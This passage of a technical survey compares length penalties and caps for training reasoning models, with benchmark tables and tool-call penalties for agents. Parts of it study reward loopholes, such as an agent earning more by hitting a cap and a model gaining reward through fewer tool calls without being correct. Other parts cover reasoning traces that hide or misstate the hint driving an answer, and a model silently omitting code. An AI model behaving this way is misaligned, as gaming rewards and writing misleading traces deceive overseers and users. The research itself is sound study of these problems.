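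The improvement in success comes partly from this method getting two attempts while the fixed setting gets one. The DeepSWE runs allow a fairer comparison because every strategy retries after a failure. For GPT-5.6-sol, two low-effort attempts solved 59.6% of tasks at an average of $1.69, a low-effort attempt followed by an extra-high one solved 76.8% at $3.80, and two extra-high attempts solved 79.9% at $6.04. Starting at low effort looks like good value for a user who can test the answer, as a programmer with a test suite can. Without a reliable check, the user can't tell which low-effort runs to repeat.

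## Whether a penalty and a cap can do the same job

A length penalty and a cap both make a model write less. A flat penalty has the same effect as a limit on the average length of the responses, while a cap limits each response separately. The cap is stricter and can reduce accuracy more for the same average length.

### Why a price per token limits the average

Suppose a trainer wants the most accurate model whose responses average at most $B$ tokens. Write $R$ for a model's average accuracy and $\bar L$ for its average length. A flat penalty instead favours the model with the highest $R - \lambda \bar L$. Suppose that this model happens to average exactly $B$ tokens. A rival with accuracy $R'$ and average length $\bar L' \le B$ can't have a higher penalised score, so

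$$R' - \lambda \bar L' \le R - \lambda B \quad\Rightarrow\quad R' \le R - \lambda(B - \bar L') \le R$$

The model that scores best under a given length penalty is also the most accurate model for some limit on average length, and raising the penalty corresponds to tightening that limit. This relationship is called Lagrangian duality, and it lets LEASH search for a penalty that produces a chosen average length.

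The constraint can also apply to accuracy. In *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025), the trainer sets a minimum accuracy and keeps shrinking the length budget as long as the model meets that minimum. This suits a developer who knows what accuracy they need but not what length is reasonable.

### Two invented problems

In this hypothetical example, a model faces an easy problem and a hard one equally often. These are its chances of solving each problem at each length.

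| Problem | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 12,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 97% | – |
| Hard | 10% | 30% | 70% |

With a penalty of 0.03 per 1,000 tokens, the net reward on the easy problem is 0.92 at 1,000 tokens and 0.85 at 4,000, so the model stops at 1,000. On the hard problem, it is 0.07 at 1,000 tokens, 0.18 at 4,000 and 0.34 at 12,000, so the model uses all 12,000.

The last 8,000 tokens on the hard problem add 0.4 to the chance of success, or 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. If the penalty per 1,000 tokens is higher than that, the model drops to 4,000 tokens. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens adds about 0.067 per 1,000 tokens, so the model drops to 1,000 once the penalty exceeds that amount.

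A cap of 4,000 tokens never allows the 12,000. It also does not penalize tokens below the limit, so a model that optimizes only for accuracy would use 4,000 tokens on the easy problem to gain two points.

| Rule | Easy | Hard | Average length | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 0.03 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 6,500 | 82.5% |
| Price of 0.06 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 2,500 | 62.5% |
| Price of 0.07 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 52.5% |
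| Cap of 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 63.5% |

A penalty could give higher accuracy than the cap at the same average length. At a penalty of exactly 0.05, responses of 4,000 and 12,000 tokens to the hard problem earn the same net reward. If the model used 12,000 tokens in three of every eight responses to that problem and 4,000 in the rest, its responses overall would average 4,000 tokens, as they do under the cap, and 70% would be right.

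If the hard problem's chance of success at 4,000 tokens drops from 30% to 15%, no penalty rate makes the model choose that length. Using 4,000 tokens beats using 12,000 only if the rate is above about 0.069, and beats using 1,000 only if it is below about 0.017. As the rate rises past 0.055, the model switches directly from 12,000 tokens to 1,000. A cap of 4,000 tokens still gives the 15% chance of success.

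Whether this matters depends on the reason for the limit. If only the total cost matters, spending 4,000 tokens on every problem is a poor choice, because a model that used 12,000 on three hard problems in every 11 and 1,000 on the rest would have the same average and solve 26%. If every answer has to arrive within the time it takes to write 4,000 tokens, the best possible solve rate is 15%, and a length penalty can achieve only 10%.

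Such jumps could also keep an adjustable penalty from settling, because average length would swing above and below the target. The swings probably mostly disappear when there are thousands of problems whose lengths jump at different penalty levels.

### Where training departs from the theory

The duality argument assumes that training finds the best model for a given price, which several runs described earlier clearly did not. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, compared the price that the theory calls for with a modified one. Both versions adjust $\lambda$ towards a target average $B$, as LEASH does. The costs they charge are

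$$\lambda\,\frac{L-B}{B} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda\,\max\left(0,\;\frac{L-B}{B}\right)$$

With a target of 1,500 tokens, the first version made DeepScaleR's outputs shrink to almost nothing early in training. By the end, it scored 47.4% over four maths sets with 3,281 tokens per response, while the second version scored 48.3% with 2,119.

Li, Ma and colleagues rejected the first version for LEASH because it pays a bonus to very short responses. But the bonus can't be the problem by itself, because every attempt gets the same constant $+\lambda$, which GRPO removes by subtracting the group's mean. This leaves an ordinary flat penalty, so the more likely cause is again that GRPO magnifies small differences in length. The second version avoids this once every attempt is within the target, because the penalties are then all zero.

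The modification also makes the penalty behave more like a cap. In the original invented example, with a target of 4,000 tokens, the model would use 4,000 on the easy problem because tokens up to the target are not penalized. Once the penalty on tokens above the target passed 0.05 per 1,000, the model would use 4,000 on the hard problem too. The cap produces the same outcome, which is 6.5 points below the best possible accuracy for an average of 4,000 tokens.

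Liu, Zhao and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the modification loses at most $B/L_{\max}$ in accuracy, where $L_{\max}$ is the longest response allowed. In their main run, $B$ was 2,000 and $L_{\max}$ about 4,000, so the bound is roughly 50 percentage points. They describe it as conservative, and the main support for the method comes from its experiments.

### Four rewards under one recipe

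The DLER paper contains the most direct comparison. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained DeepSeek's distilled 7B model with their repaired version of GRPO and a 4,000-token target, changing only the reward between runs. They tested four rewards: a plain cap, a penalty that follows a cosine curve around the target, L1-Max, and Laser, which uses a step function based on the target.

On MATH, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench, some rewards gave shorter responses and others gave higher accuracy, but none gave higher accuracy at the same average length. The training recipe made a larger difference. The Laser model trained with this recipe was more accurate than two models released by Laser's developers, and its responses were the same length or shorter.

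This is good evidence that elaborate rewards add little once the update rule works, but it covers only one model, one subject and one target length. All four rewards are built around the 4,000-token target, and none is a fixed penalty per token. With the slope its designers used, L1-Max gives no reward for a correct answer longer than about 5,700 tokens, so it also works as a cap. In the invented example, the penalty did better because it left room for a 12,000-token answer. All four rewards discourage answers that long, so comparing them can't test that advantage.

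*SLAT* (2026) compares a cap of 1,024 tokens with penalties that have no fixed target and are based on the lengths within each group. The runs differ only in the reward. The table gives results for the cap and two penalties, averaged over five datasets.

| Reward | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cap at 1,024 tokens | 46.2% | 923 |
| Max–min penalty | 45.7% | 617 |
| Mean-based penalty | 43.9% | 515 |

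The max–min penalty used a third fewer tokens and lost half a point of accuracy. On the two hardest datasets, the cap was 1.7 points more accurate but used 35% to 40% more tokens. The token counts differ too much to rank the methods, and all three results could lie on the same frontier of accuracy against token use. The penalties also had a small tuning advantage, because each of their numbers is the better result from two penalty strengths.

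Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, tested many lengths instead of one, but only with penalties. They trained DeepSeek's 1.5B model with Arora and Zanette's penalty, with the Adaptive Length Penalty, and with DRPO, which gives more weight to short correct answers but never discourages a correct answer for being long. The other settings were the same for all three, including a loose cap of 16,000 tokens. All three methods gave similar curves on four maths benchmarks. As responses grew longer, accuracy rose to a peak and then levelled off or fell. The Adaptive Length Penalty produced the same pattern on two coding benchmarks. So the choice of penalty formula also seems to matter little, at least for small models.

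### The cap inside most penalty experiments

Many runs meant to test a penalty also have a tight cap, which makes it hard to tell which one shortened the responses. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, tested the cap alone by training DeepScaleR with plain GRPO in a 4,000-token window. Across five maths sets, average length fell from 5,118 tokens to 3,775 and accuracy rose from 52.4% to 53.6%. LAPO, which uses a length-aware reward, was trained in the same window and reached 53.3% with 4,127 tokens.

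The accuracy gain is partly an artefact, because Wang and colleagues chose the best checkpoint using AIME 2024, one of the five benchmarks. Accuracy also became erratic and gradually fell later in training. Still, when a method is trained under a tight cap, a gain can be attributed to its penalty only if the method outperforms the cap alone.

LACONIC passes this test. The table shows average accuracy and token counts across four maths datasets. Both trained versions had a cap of about 4,000 tokens.

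| Model | Original | Cap only | Cap and adjusted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 51.1%, 5,176 | 48.4%, 3,484 | 50.3%, 2,462 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 46.7%, 9,940 | 44.5%, 4,892 | 44.6%, 2,914 |

The cap alone accounts for 62% of the shortening in the first model and 72% in the second. The penalty then removed many more tokens without lowering accuracy, so changing the reward did improve the trade-off between accuracy and length here. This doesn't necessarily contradict Liu, Dong and colleagues, because the cap-only runs used standard GRPO without their fixes, and the penalty could be compensating for the faults those fixes address.

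Other dissent comes from methods that treat parts of a response differently, such as SWAP from Li, Li and colleagues. Wang and colleagues add no length reward. They found that about 29% of right answers written within 8,000 tokens fail when cut to 4,000, mostly because only the final answer or closing steps are missing. Their method stops discouraging the 30% of steps in a failed attempt that the model was most confident about, and stops reinforcing the 30% in a right attempt that it was least confident about. This reached 54.5% accuracy with 3,407 tokens, which was more accurate and used fewer tokens than the cap alone. *SLAT* also reports a better trade-off from trimming individual segments. Deciding which parts of a response deserve credit looks more promising than refining a score for the whole response.

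According to *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), the problem instead comes from adding correctness and length into one reward, which either collapses length on easy tasks or suppresses reasoning on hard ones. The paper's method calculates a separate advantage for length, among correct answers only, and uses up to 60% fewer tokens on easier benchmarks.

### A cap shared between problems

The strongest claim for caps comes from *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). They gave a model three problems at once, with 5,120 tokens to share between them, and rewarded it for the proportion it got right and for formatting its answers properly. When tested afterwards on single problems, JustRL, a 1.5B model, used 56% fewer tokens on average across five maths sets (2,628, down from 5,945), while its average accuracy fell only slightly, from 64.4% to 64.0%. On AIME 2025 it lost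 6.7 points, or two problems out of 30. Qwen3-4B-Thinking used 16% to 32% fewer tokens and scored higher on all five sets.

When Yang and colleagues added a flat length penalty instead, accuracy fell to zero. They conclude that constraints are fundamentally superior to penalties.

That claim is too strong, because they tried one form of penalty at two settings, while Nohara and colleagues trained models with three forms and got usable results from all of them. The penalty was also steep at the first setting, where a response of maximum length lost 1 point and each right answer earned only about 0.67. At the second, a right answer earned about 1.67, so careful work should have increased the reward, and the collapse looks like a failure of training. GRPO's usual magnification of reward differences may not explain the collapse, because the advantage formula they give omits division by the standard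 deviation.

A shared cap is also closer to a length penalty than to a separate cap on each problem. Suppose the two original invented problems share 13,000 tokens. The best split is 1,000 for the easy one and 12,000 for the hard one, the same as under a penalty of 0.03, because extra tokens for the easy problem have to come from the hard one. A separate cap of 6,500 on each problem would rule out the 12,000. Yang and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence for limiting average token use, and for doing so without a length term in the reward.

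### Average cost and worst-case cost

Li, Ma and colleagues first state their goal for LEASH as a limit on the length of every response, then replace it with a limit on the average length because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce the strict version. The average is usually what matters to a company that pays for millions of responses. Limiting it is much less useful for meeting a deadline or running on a machine with limited memory, because an average of 2,500 tokens still allows up to a quarter of responses to reach 10,000.

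As with LEASH, even the average length can exceed the target on harder problems. With a target of 2,000 tokens, LACONIC's DeepScaleR model averaged 1,556 on MATH and 3,976 on AIME 2024.

Training with a cap also doesn't guarantee that a model will stay under that limit when it is used, so only a run-time cap can guarantee a maximum length. The capped model in *SLAT* averaged 1,140 tokens on its hardest dataset, above the 1,024 it was allowed in training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models carry over reasoning habits learned from short answers to problems that need longer answers.

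### Training time, tuning and gaming

In the DLER comparison, training with a plain cap still took less time than training with L1-Max or Laser, which ran without a cutoff. This advantage shrinks when the penalty run also has a cap. LACONIC's training steps were 19% faster than plain GRPO's and used 22% less GPU memory, because the penalty shortened the responses.

Raising the penalty just to eliminate slow attempts is riskier. *DARTS* (2026) reports that doing so lowered performance on later tests by 2% to 7%. Its method leaves the reward unchanged and builds each training group from the shortest attempts plus the single longest one, so a long correct answer can still receive a large positive advantage.

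Penalties remain harder to set by hand than caps. Nohara and colleagues found that the best penalty strength varied between methods and models, and one of their runs failed, then succeeded when repeated with the same settings. Adjusting the penalty strength automatically to meet a target length removes much of this difference. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues lowered only the target, from 2,000 tokens to 1,000, average length fell from 2,462 to 1,643 tokens and accuracy fell from 50.3% to 47.1%. Their method still has a step size and a maximum penalty strength to set, and they lowered the maximum when they tested a larger step size.

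A fixed per-token penalty can reward giving up on any problem the model rarely solves, whereas a cap does so only when the model can't finish within the limit. LACONIC limits the penalty weight $\lambda$ to prevent a related problem, in which a short wrong answer outscores a long correct one. With a target of 2,000 tokens and a cap of 4,000, any $\lambda$ below 1 prevents this.

Some developers combine the two methods. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes a penalty that rises just before a hard maximum and, for right answers, is weaker on problems the model seldom solves. The coding agent in *FrogNano* has a free allowance of $N$ tokens as well as several caps. A finished solution of $n$ tokens earns

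$$R = 1 - \alpha \ln(n/N) \quad\text{for } n > N$$

Each doubling beyond the allowance adds the same penalty, about $0.69\alpha$, so each extra token adds less as the attempt grows. The count includes reasoning, ordinary text and tool calls, so the agent can't avoid the penalty by moving its reasoning into ordinary text or tool calls.

However, combining a penalty with a cap can create a new loophole. In *FrogNano*, an attempt that solves the task but hits a cap earns a flat 0.5, while one that solves it and stops before a cap earns less than that once $n$ exceeds $N e^{1/(2\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, this threshold is 2.7 times the free allowance. Past that point, an agent that has solved the task would earn more by running into a cap than by stopping.

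## What is lost when reasoning is shortened

A model can get much worse at the few problems that need long reasoning while its average accuracy stays almost the same. A model that writes less may drop a promising idea before working it out, or choose a quicker but less reliable method from the start. The software may also cut the model off before it finishes.

A run-time cap cuts off any reasoning that exceeds it. Length penalties and training caps can both change the method a model chooses, although the evidence comes from a few tasks and small models. There is little evidence that either makes models drop good ideas more often, a fault researchers first measured in models whose reasoning nobody had tried to shorten.

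### Dropping a promising idea

In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "underthinking" for models that abandon promising lines of reasoning too early. They studied QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on hard maths and science questions. They used another model to split each response into "thoughts" wherever a word such as "alternatively" marked a real change of approach. They then gave two more models the problem, the correct answer and a single thought, and used them to judge whether that thought could have led to the answer.

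Their measure covers only responses that ended in a wrong answer, and gives each of them the score

$$u = 1 - \frac{\text{tokens up to the end of the first promising thought}}{\text{tokens in the whole response}}$$

A model's underthinking score on a test is the average of the scores for individual responses. A response with no promising thought scores zero, because the model had no good idea to abandon. In one response of 7,681 tokens, the first thought was sound and ended at token 411. The score is 0.946, the share of tokens that came after that thought. The model went through 24 more thoughts and finished with a guess.

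On average, wrong responses used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched lines of thought 418% more often. A response can therefore be far too long even though the model developed each idea too little. The stronger model was not consistently better. On AIME 2024, R1 scored 37% and QwQ 65%, but on the hardest MATH-500 problems R1 scored 65% and QwQ 58%.

Wang and colleagues also report that over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one promising thought. However, the judges wrongly approved about 18% of the bad thoughts in a check on 90 examples, which weakens this evidence. If such errors were independent, a response with six thoughts, all bad, would have a 70% chance of appearing to contain a good one.

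Their intervention is better evidence. For the first 600 tokens of each thought, the software cuts the odds of words such as "alternatively" by a factor of about 20. QwQ's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. R1's rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%, which could be chance. Prompting R1 to finish every idea didn't help, and its accuracy was 72.4%.

This method penalises changes of direction rather than length, but a length penalty may also reduce them. In a 2026 study of side effects, Qwen3-4B wrote "wait" less often per token as it was trained with Arora and Zanette's penalty. The longest correct attempt at a problem usually contained the word at a higher rate than the shortest correct one, so training that favours short attempts discourages it. However, "wait" often introduces a check, so the model may lose useful checks along with needless changes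 of direction.

### Losses on hard problems

*Correct, Concise and Complete* (Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues) trained Qwen3-8B on 13,000 maths problems using several of the caps and penalties described earlier. The table gives accuracy and average token count on two maths benchmarks, on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and on LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
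|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6%, 4,837 | 68.5%, 17,402 | 55.5%, 7,284 | 73.1%, 10,261 |
| Cap at 16,000 | 94.0%, 4,388 | 67.0%, 15,707 | 55.9%, 6,712 | 72.5%, 9,909 |
| Cap at 8,000 | 93.8%, 3,369 | 61.9%, 12,758 | 54.9%, 5,535 | 73.1%, 8,772 |
| Cap at 8,000, then 4,000 | 93.4%, 2,703 | 55.5%, 10,770 | 54.5%, 4,642 | 71.3%, 7,972 |
| Kimi k1.5 penalty | 92.2%, 1,734 | 50.2%, 7,475 | 53.8%, 3,011 | 69.4%, 6,273 |
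| Penalty after first right answer | 94.0%, 3,098 | 63.9%, 13,017 | 55.5%, 5,560 | 71.7%, 9,089 |

The tightest cap lowered scores by 0.2 points on MATH-500 and 13 points on AIME 2025. The Kimi penalty lowered them by 1.4 and 18.3 points. A developer who tested only on MATH-500 would conclude that either method had almost no effect on accuracy. The average over all seven benchmarks in the study also understates the loss on AIME, since it fell by only 3.0 points with the cap and 5.1 with the penalty.

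The maths tests allowed 40,000 tokens, far more than the trained models used on average, so cut-offs during the test explain little of the loss. The models had learned either to stop sooner or to attempt the problems differently, and it isn't possible to tell which from accuracy alone. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because the same cap lowered accuracy by only 4.3 points on AIME 2024.

Outside maths, responses became shorter too, although the training used only maths problems. The losses there were much smaller, at 1.0 to 1.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 1.8 to 3.7 on LiveCodeBench for the two harshest methods. (This version of LiveCodeBench has only 55 problems, so small differences there mean little.)

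The last row is the most surprising. Rakotonirina and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on its own shortest correct answers, then penalised only the text after the first correct answer, measured as a share of the whole response. The experiments with APR suggested that this text is mostly waste, yet accuracy on AIME 2025 still fell by 4.6 points and was only two points higher than with an 8,000-token cap at a similar length.

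One possible reason is that the trained model less often checked an answer by solving the problem a second way, which is more useful than repeating the first method. The training also seems to have shortened the reasoning before the first correct answer, which the penalty was not meant to affect.

Shortening reasoning may not be safer for larger models. The same method cut Qwen3-32B's average length by 41% and its average accuracy by 2.7 points, compared with 23% and 0.9 points for the 8B model.

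Hard problems don't always suffer most. With their strongest penalty, $\alpha = 0.4$, Arora and Zanette's 7B model lost more accuracy on easy problems:

| Benchmark | Before training | $\alpha = 0.4$ | Fewer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.6%, 1,626 | 82.3%, 106 | 93% |
| MATH-500 | 93.3%, 4,044 | 83.3%, 1,719 | 57% |
| AIME 2024 | 55.7%, 13,173 | 51.3%, 9,832 | 25% |

An average of 106 tokens is very little for a word problem with several steps. The penalty had left the AIME responses relatively long, so their accuracy fell less. Length alone does not determine the loss. On MATH-500, this model scored 83.3% with about 1,700 tokens, while Qwen3-8B scored 92.2% with almost the same number. The loss depends on how much of the removed text the model needed, so a developer has to test easy and hard problems separately.

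### A soft budget and long calculations

*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed breakdown. Its models choose between listed options, for example whether a company's policy allows a request or not, and give a probability for each. If the top option gets less than 90%, the model reasons for up to 4,096 tokens and then gives new probabilities. If the reasoning hits that limit, the software ends it and takes the probabilities from the partial reasoning.

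The training reward is the improvement in the probabilities, minus 0.1 points for every 1,000 tokens over a soft budget. Moving from full confidence in a wrong option to full confidence in the right one earns 1 point.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the models on DecisionPivot, a set of 7,800 generated questions. Most come in pairs whose questions differ in one detail that changes the answer. Pair accuracy counts a pair only if the model gets both questions right. They also used 2,986 ordinary questions like those in training. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model.

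| Training | DecisionPivot pairs | Ordinary questions | Tokens, ordinary questions | Traces finished, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.4% | 74.4% | 1,140 | 89.5% |
| Budget of 512 | 52.9% | 74.6% | 511 | 99.7% |
| Budget of 2,048 | 59.2% | 74.3% | 677 | 99.3% |
| Budget of 3,072 | 59.9% | 74.8% | 722 | 99.3% |
| No length penalty | 61.7% | 74.5% | 1,186 | 91.6% |

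On the ordinary questions, the 512-token budget cut reasoning by more than half without lowering accuracy. Reasoning added only about two points of accuracy there, so shortening it could do little harm. On DecisionPivot, where many questions need a calculation, the same budget lowered accuracy by 7.5 points.

The run without a length penalty had the best pair accuracy, but about a third of its DecisionPivot traces did not finish within 4,096 tokens. With the 3,072-token budget, only about a tenth did not finish. The two runs differed in accuracy by 1.8 points, not much more than the uncertainty. For the smaller change from 60.4% to 59.9%, Zhuang and colleagues give an interval from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 0.8.

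Results varied with how long the model had reasoned about a question before this training. With the 2,048-token budget, the 4B model gained 2.5 points on questions where its earlier traces had been under 512 tokens, and lost 5.9 points where they had been between 2,048 and 4,095. Raising the budget to 3,072 reduced that loss to 4.2 points.

Before training, the 9B model often repeated itself until the software stopped it, and 54% of its DecisionPivot traces never finished. With the 3,072-token budget, accuracy on the questions with unfinished traces rose by 7.3 points, and overall pair accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.9%. But on questions whose traces before training were 2,048 to 4,095 tokens long, accuracy fell by 3.4 points, or by 5.8 with the 2,048-token budget.

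Some of these gains and losses may be luck. Even without any training, a long trace that barely finished might run out of tokens on a second try, and one that ran out might finish. Running the untrained model twice would measure this effect. Luck doesn't explain why the tighter budget hurt long calculations more in both models, so that result is more convincing.

The 27B model already reasoned briefly, averaging 313 tokens on the ordinary questions, and its accuracy barely changed.

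A length penalty can therefore protect a model from cut-offs, but with somewhat worse performance on problems that need a long calculation. The penalty itself seems to prevent the cut-offs. When Zhuang and colleagues replaced the rest of the reward with random noise in a test on an earlier version of the model, nearly every trace still finished.

### Choosing a cheaper method

The clearest examples of a changed method come from the side-effects study, in which researchers trained the model on 2,400 maths problems and then examined tasks outside maths.

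One task was to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens with a single error, "independant". The original model usually went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After 100 training steps with $\alpha = 0.4$, accuracy was 84%. In half of the failures, the model started with a plan to check whole paragraphs and then reported no errors. When prompted to work step by step, it went back to checking each word.

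This suggests that a length penalty can affect how a model plans its work, not only how wordy it is. But the sample is small. With 100 attempts per model, the ten-point difference is about 2.3 standard errors, and the paragraph method accounts for only about eight of the failures. All the attempts used the same text. The baseline was also the model before any reinforcement learning, so some of the change may come from training on maths in general.

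In a second task, the model had to move one function out of a class and return the complete program. After stronger training, it often made the change correctly but stopped writing where the old function had been, leaving out the rest of the class. This sharply lowered accuracy on two programs, and in both the missing code needed no edits. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later part needed an edit, the model wrote that part out and performance recovered.

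So the model found the necessary change but skipped the copying. This is less worrying than missing the change, but a user who asked for a complete program would still get a broken one.

Ordinary conversation changed less. On 100 real user requests, a judge model's ratings showed no clear difference in errors, confusion or tone between models trained with and without the penalty. On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, three penalised models refused bluntly more often and refused with an explanation less often.

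Training caps can influence the choice of method as well. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to choose chess moves, with a reward based only on the move and three different caps on output:

- At 2,048 tokens, the model often listed legal moves at length without analysing them.
- At 1,024, it settled on traces of about 200 tokens and reached similar accuracy.
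- At 512, training did not converge.

In the 2,048-token run, traces of 256 to 512 tokens were right 86% of the time, while those above 1,024 tokens were right 27% of the time. Kim and colleagues interpret the long traces as a sign of confusion. Harder positions could also cause both longer traces and more mistakes, so the figures don't show that shorter traces would have been right more often.

The paper describes the methods learned under the two looser caps as shortcuts. Under the tighter of those two caps, the shortcut used fewer tokens and was no less accurate, so it isn't clear that anything was lost. The 512-token run is a better warning because it shows that a cap can be so tight that the model rarely finds a successful approach to learn from.

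### Whether a short trace reveals what drove the answer

People who supervise models use the reasoning trace to see why a model gave a particular answer. A shorter trace might leave out the real reason, or it might contain less text that obscures that reason.

The usual test of whether a reasoning trace discloses what influenced the answer comes from Anthropic. Researchers add a hint to a question, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. If the model uses the hint, they check whether the trace mentions it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time, averaged over several types of hint, so traces can often omit such influences even when nobody has shortened the reasoning.

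A later version of Arora and Zanette's paper tested disclosure of the hint, which the first version did not, and reported that length penalties reduced it in the 1.5B and 7B models. The test searched the traces for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". The side-effects study came to the opposite conclusion using a stricter definition, with a judge model, GPT-5.1-mini, deciding whether the trace gave the hint as a reason for the answer. A trace that mentions the professor and then says the model will reason independently counts as disclosure in the word search but not under the stricter definition.

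Both results can be true. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer 100 times before training and 100 times after.

| Traces | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mention the hint | 60 | 45 |
| Give the hint as a reason | 20 | 30 |

Disclosure fell from 60% to 45% as measured by the word search but rose from 20% to 30% as measured by the judge. The model mentions the hint less often but is more direct about relying on it.

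The disagreement seems to be mostly about what counts as disclosure. When the later researchers tested Arora and Zanette's models and counted any mention of the hint as disclosure, their results agreed with the original ones within the margin of error for all but one model. Under the stricter definition, disclosure in those same models rose as the penalty became stronger.

The stricter definition comes closer to measuring what drove the answer. If a model writes that it will ignore the professor and then switches to the professor's answer, its trace is misleading. But a mention still helps a person reading the trace, because it shows that the hint was there and might have mattered, so the fall in mentions is a loss for that reader.

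Moving the hint from the start of the prompt to the middle or the end also changed the disclosure rate considerably. Each rate is based only on the questions where that model switched its answer, so two models' rates may be based on different questions.

Still, the evidence for an increase under the stricter definition is fairly broad. The increase appeared on 5,000 general-knowledge questions in Qwen3-4B, in an 8B Nemotron model and in DeepSeek's 7B model, and it grew as the models' maths responses became shorter. In the most heavily penalised Qwen3-4B model, about 59% of the increase remained after the researchers adjusted for the shorter traces, and they found no convincing reason for the remainder.

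The models were also asked directly whether the hint had influenced their answer, with one version of the question where "yes" was an admission and another where "no" was. When the trace had mentioned the hint, the penalised models admitted its influence more often, even if the trace they read was written by the original model.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can damage reasoning traces even without a length penalty, so any test of this kind needs a comparison with it. When Kim and colleagues rewarded an 8B model only for its chess moves, the share of traces whose conclusion matched the analysis in the trace fell from 97.8% to 31.2%. The side-effects study included runs without a length penalty, which makes its result more credible. But the largest model it trained had 8 billion parameters, and much larger models may behave differently.

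Disclosing a hint is also different from disclosing a shortcut. In the code-rewriting task, a judge model could not tell from the traces whether the program would be incomplete, because the model doing the rewriting never wrote that it was going to leave code out.

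## Penalising the steps and tool calls of agents

Much of an agent's cost comes from its tool calls, so several training methods penalise calls instead of tokens. A call can provide information that the model could not have worked out from what it has already read or learned, such as yesterday's election result or the output of a long program. If the agent skips a call it needs, it has to guess.

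Each tool result also joins the history that the model rereads on every later turn. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *CARE-PO* on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, calculations and reading files. Per question, Qwen3.5-9B made 8.26 calls on average, wrote about 1,900 tokens and received 13,100 tokens of results, but processed 104,400 tokens in total. At that average result length, the first result in a nine-turn run adds about 13,000 tokens of reading and the last adds 1,600, although prompt caching narrows the difference in cost.

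Tools also differ in cost. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, show that another tool is worth adding only if its expected benefit per unit of cost exceeds the price $\lambda$. This is the rule for a flat length penalty, applied to tools. Suppose a database adds 0.3 to the chance of success for 3 units of cost, and a search adds 0.2 for 1 unit. If $\lambda$ is 0.15 per unit, only the search is worth adding, although the database raises the chance of success more. Feng and colleagues apply the rule before a run starts, to choose which tools the agent gets. Most training penalties penalise every call equally, whatever the tool costs.

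### Comparing attempts with the fewest calls

One of the first tool-call penalties was OTC, from Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More*. For each question, the trainer records $n$, the fewest calls in any correct attempt so far. A wrong attempt earns nothing, and a correct one with $m$ calls earns

$$r = \begin{cases} \sin\left(\dfrac{\pi m}{m+n}\right) & n > 0 \\[8pt] \cos\left(\dfrac{\pi m}{2m+c}\right) & n = 0 \end{cases}$$

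Here $c$ is the maximum number of calls allowed, which was 4 in the search experiments. An attempt that matches the record earns 1. Multiplying the call score by the correctness score prevents the model from raising its reward by making fewer calls without getting the answer right, which happened when Wang and colleagues tried adding the two scores.

The record can only fall, so the same attempt can earn less later in training:

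| Fewest calls so far | Correct, 2 calls | Correct, 4 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | – | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Once the model finds a one-call answer, the reward gap between the two attempts grows from 0.13 to 0.28. This gap matters under GRPO, whereas a lower reward for every attempt in a group would not matter by itself. A lucky guess can also set the record for fewest calls to zero. After that, every call on that question reduces the reward, even if the model would usually get the answer wrong without one.

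The table below compares OTC with training on correctness alone, using GRPO in both cases. Each cell gives accuracy and the average number of tool calls. The tool was a search engine for Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which are sets of factual questions, and a Python interpreter for AIME.

| Model and benchmark | Correctness only | OTC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 39.9%, 1.70 | 44.4%, 0.99 |
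| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 34.1%, 2.11 | 36.6%, 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 23.3%, 2.2 | 20.0%, 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 36.7%, 2.1 | 36.7%, 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 26.7%, 2.1 | 23.3%, 0.8 |

OTC removed at least 40% of the calls in every row. The gains in search accuracy are less certain, because GRPO was unstable in these experiments and the baseline was weak. With PPO, an older and steadier training algorithm, accuracy on Natural Questions barely changed (44.9% to 44.6%) while calls fell from 3.28 to 1.04. Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt to tell the model to search only when it lacked some knowledge, which may explain some of the reduction in calls.

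The search agents mostly ended up making about one call per question, which is too few for some questions. On 2Wiki, whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia pages, the 7B model trained with GRPO averaged 0.94 calls and its accuracy fell from 34.0% to 31.1%.

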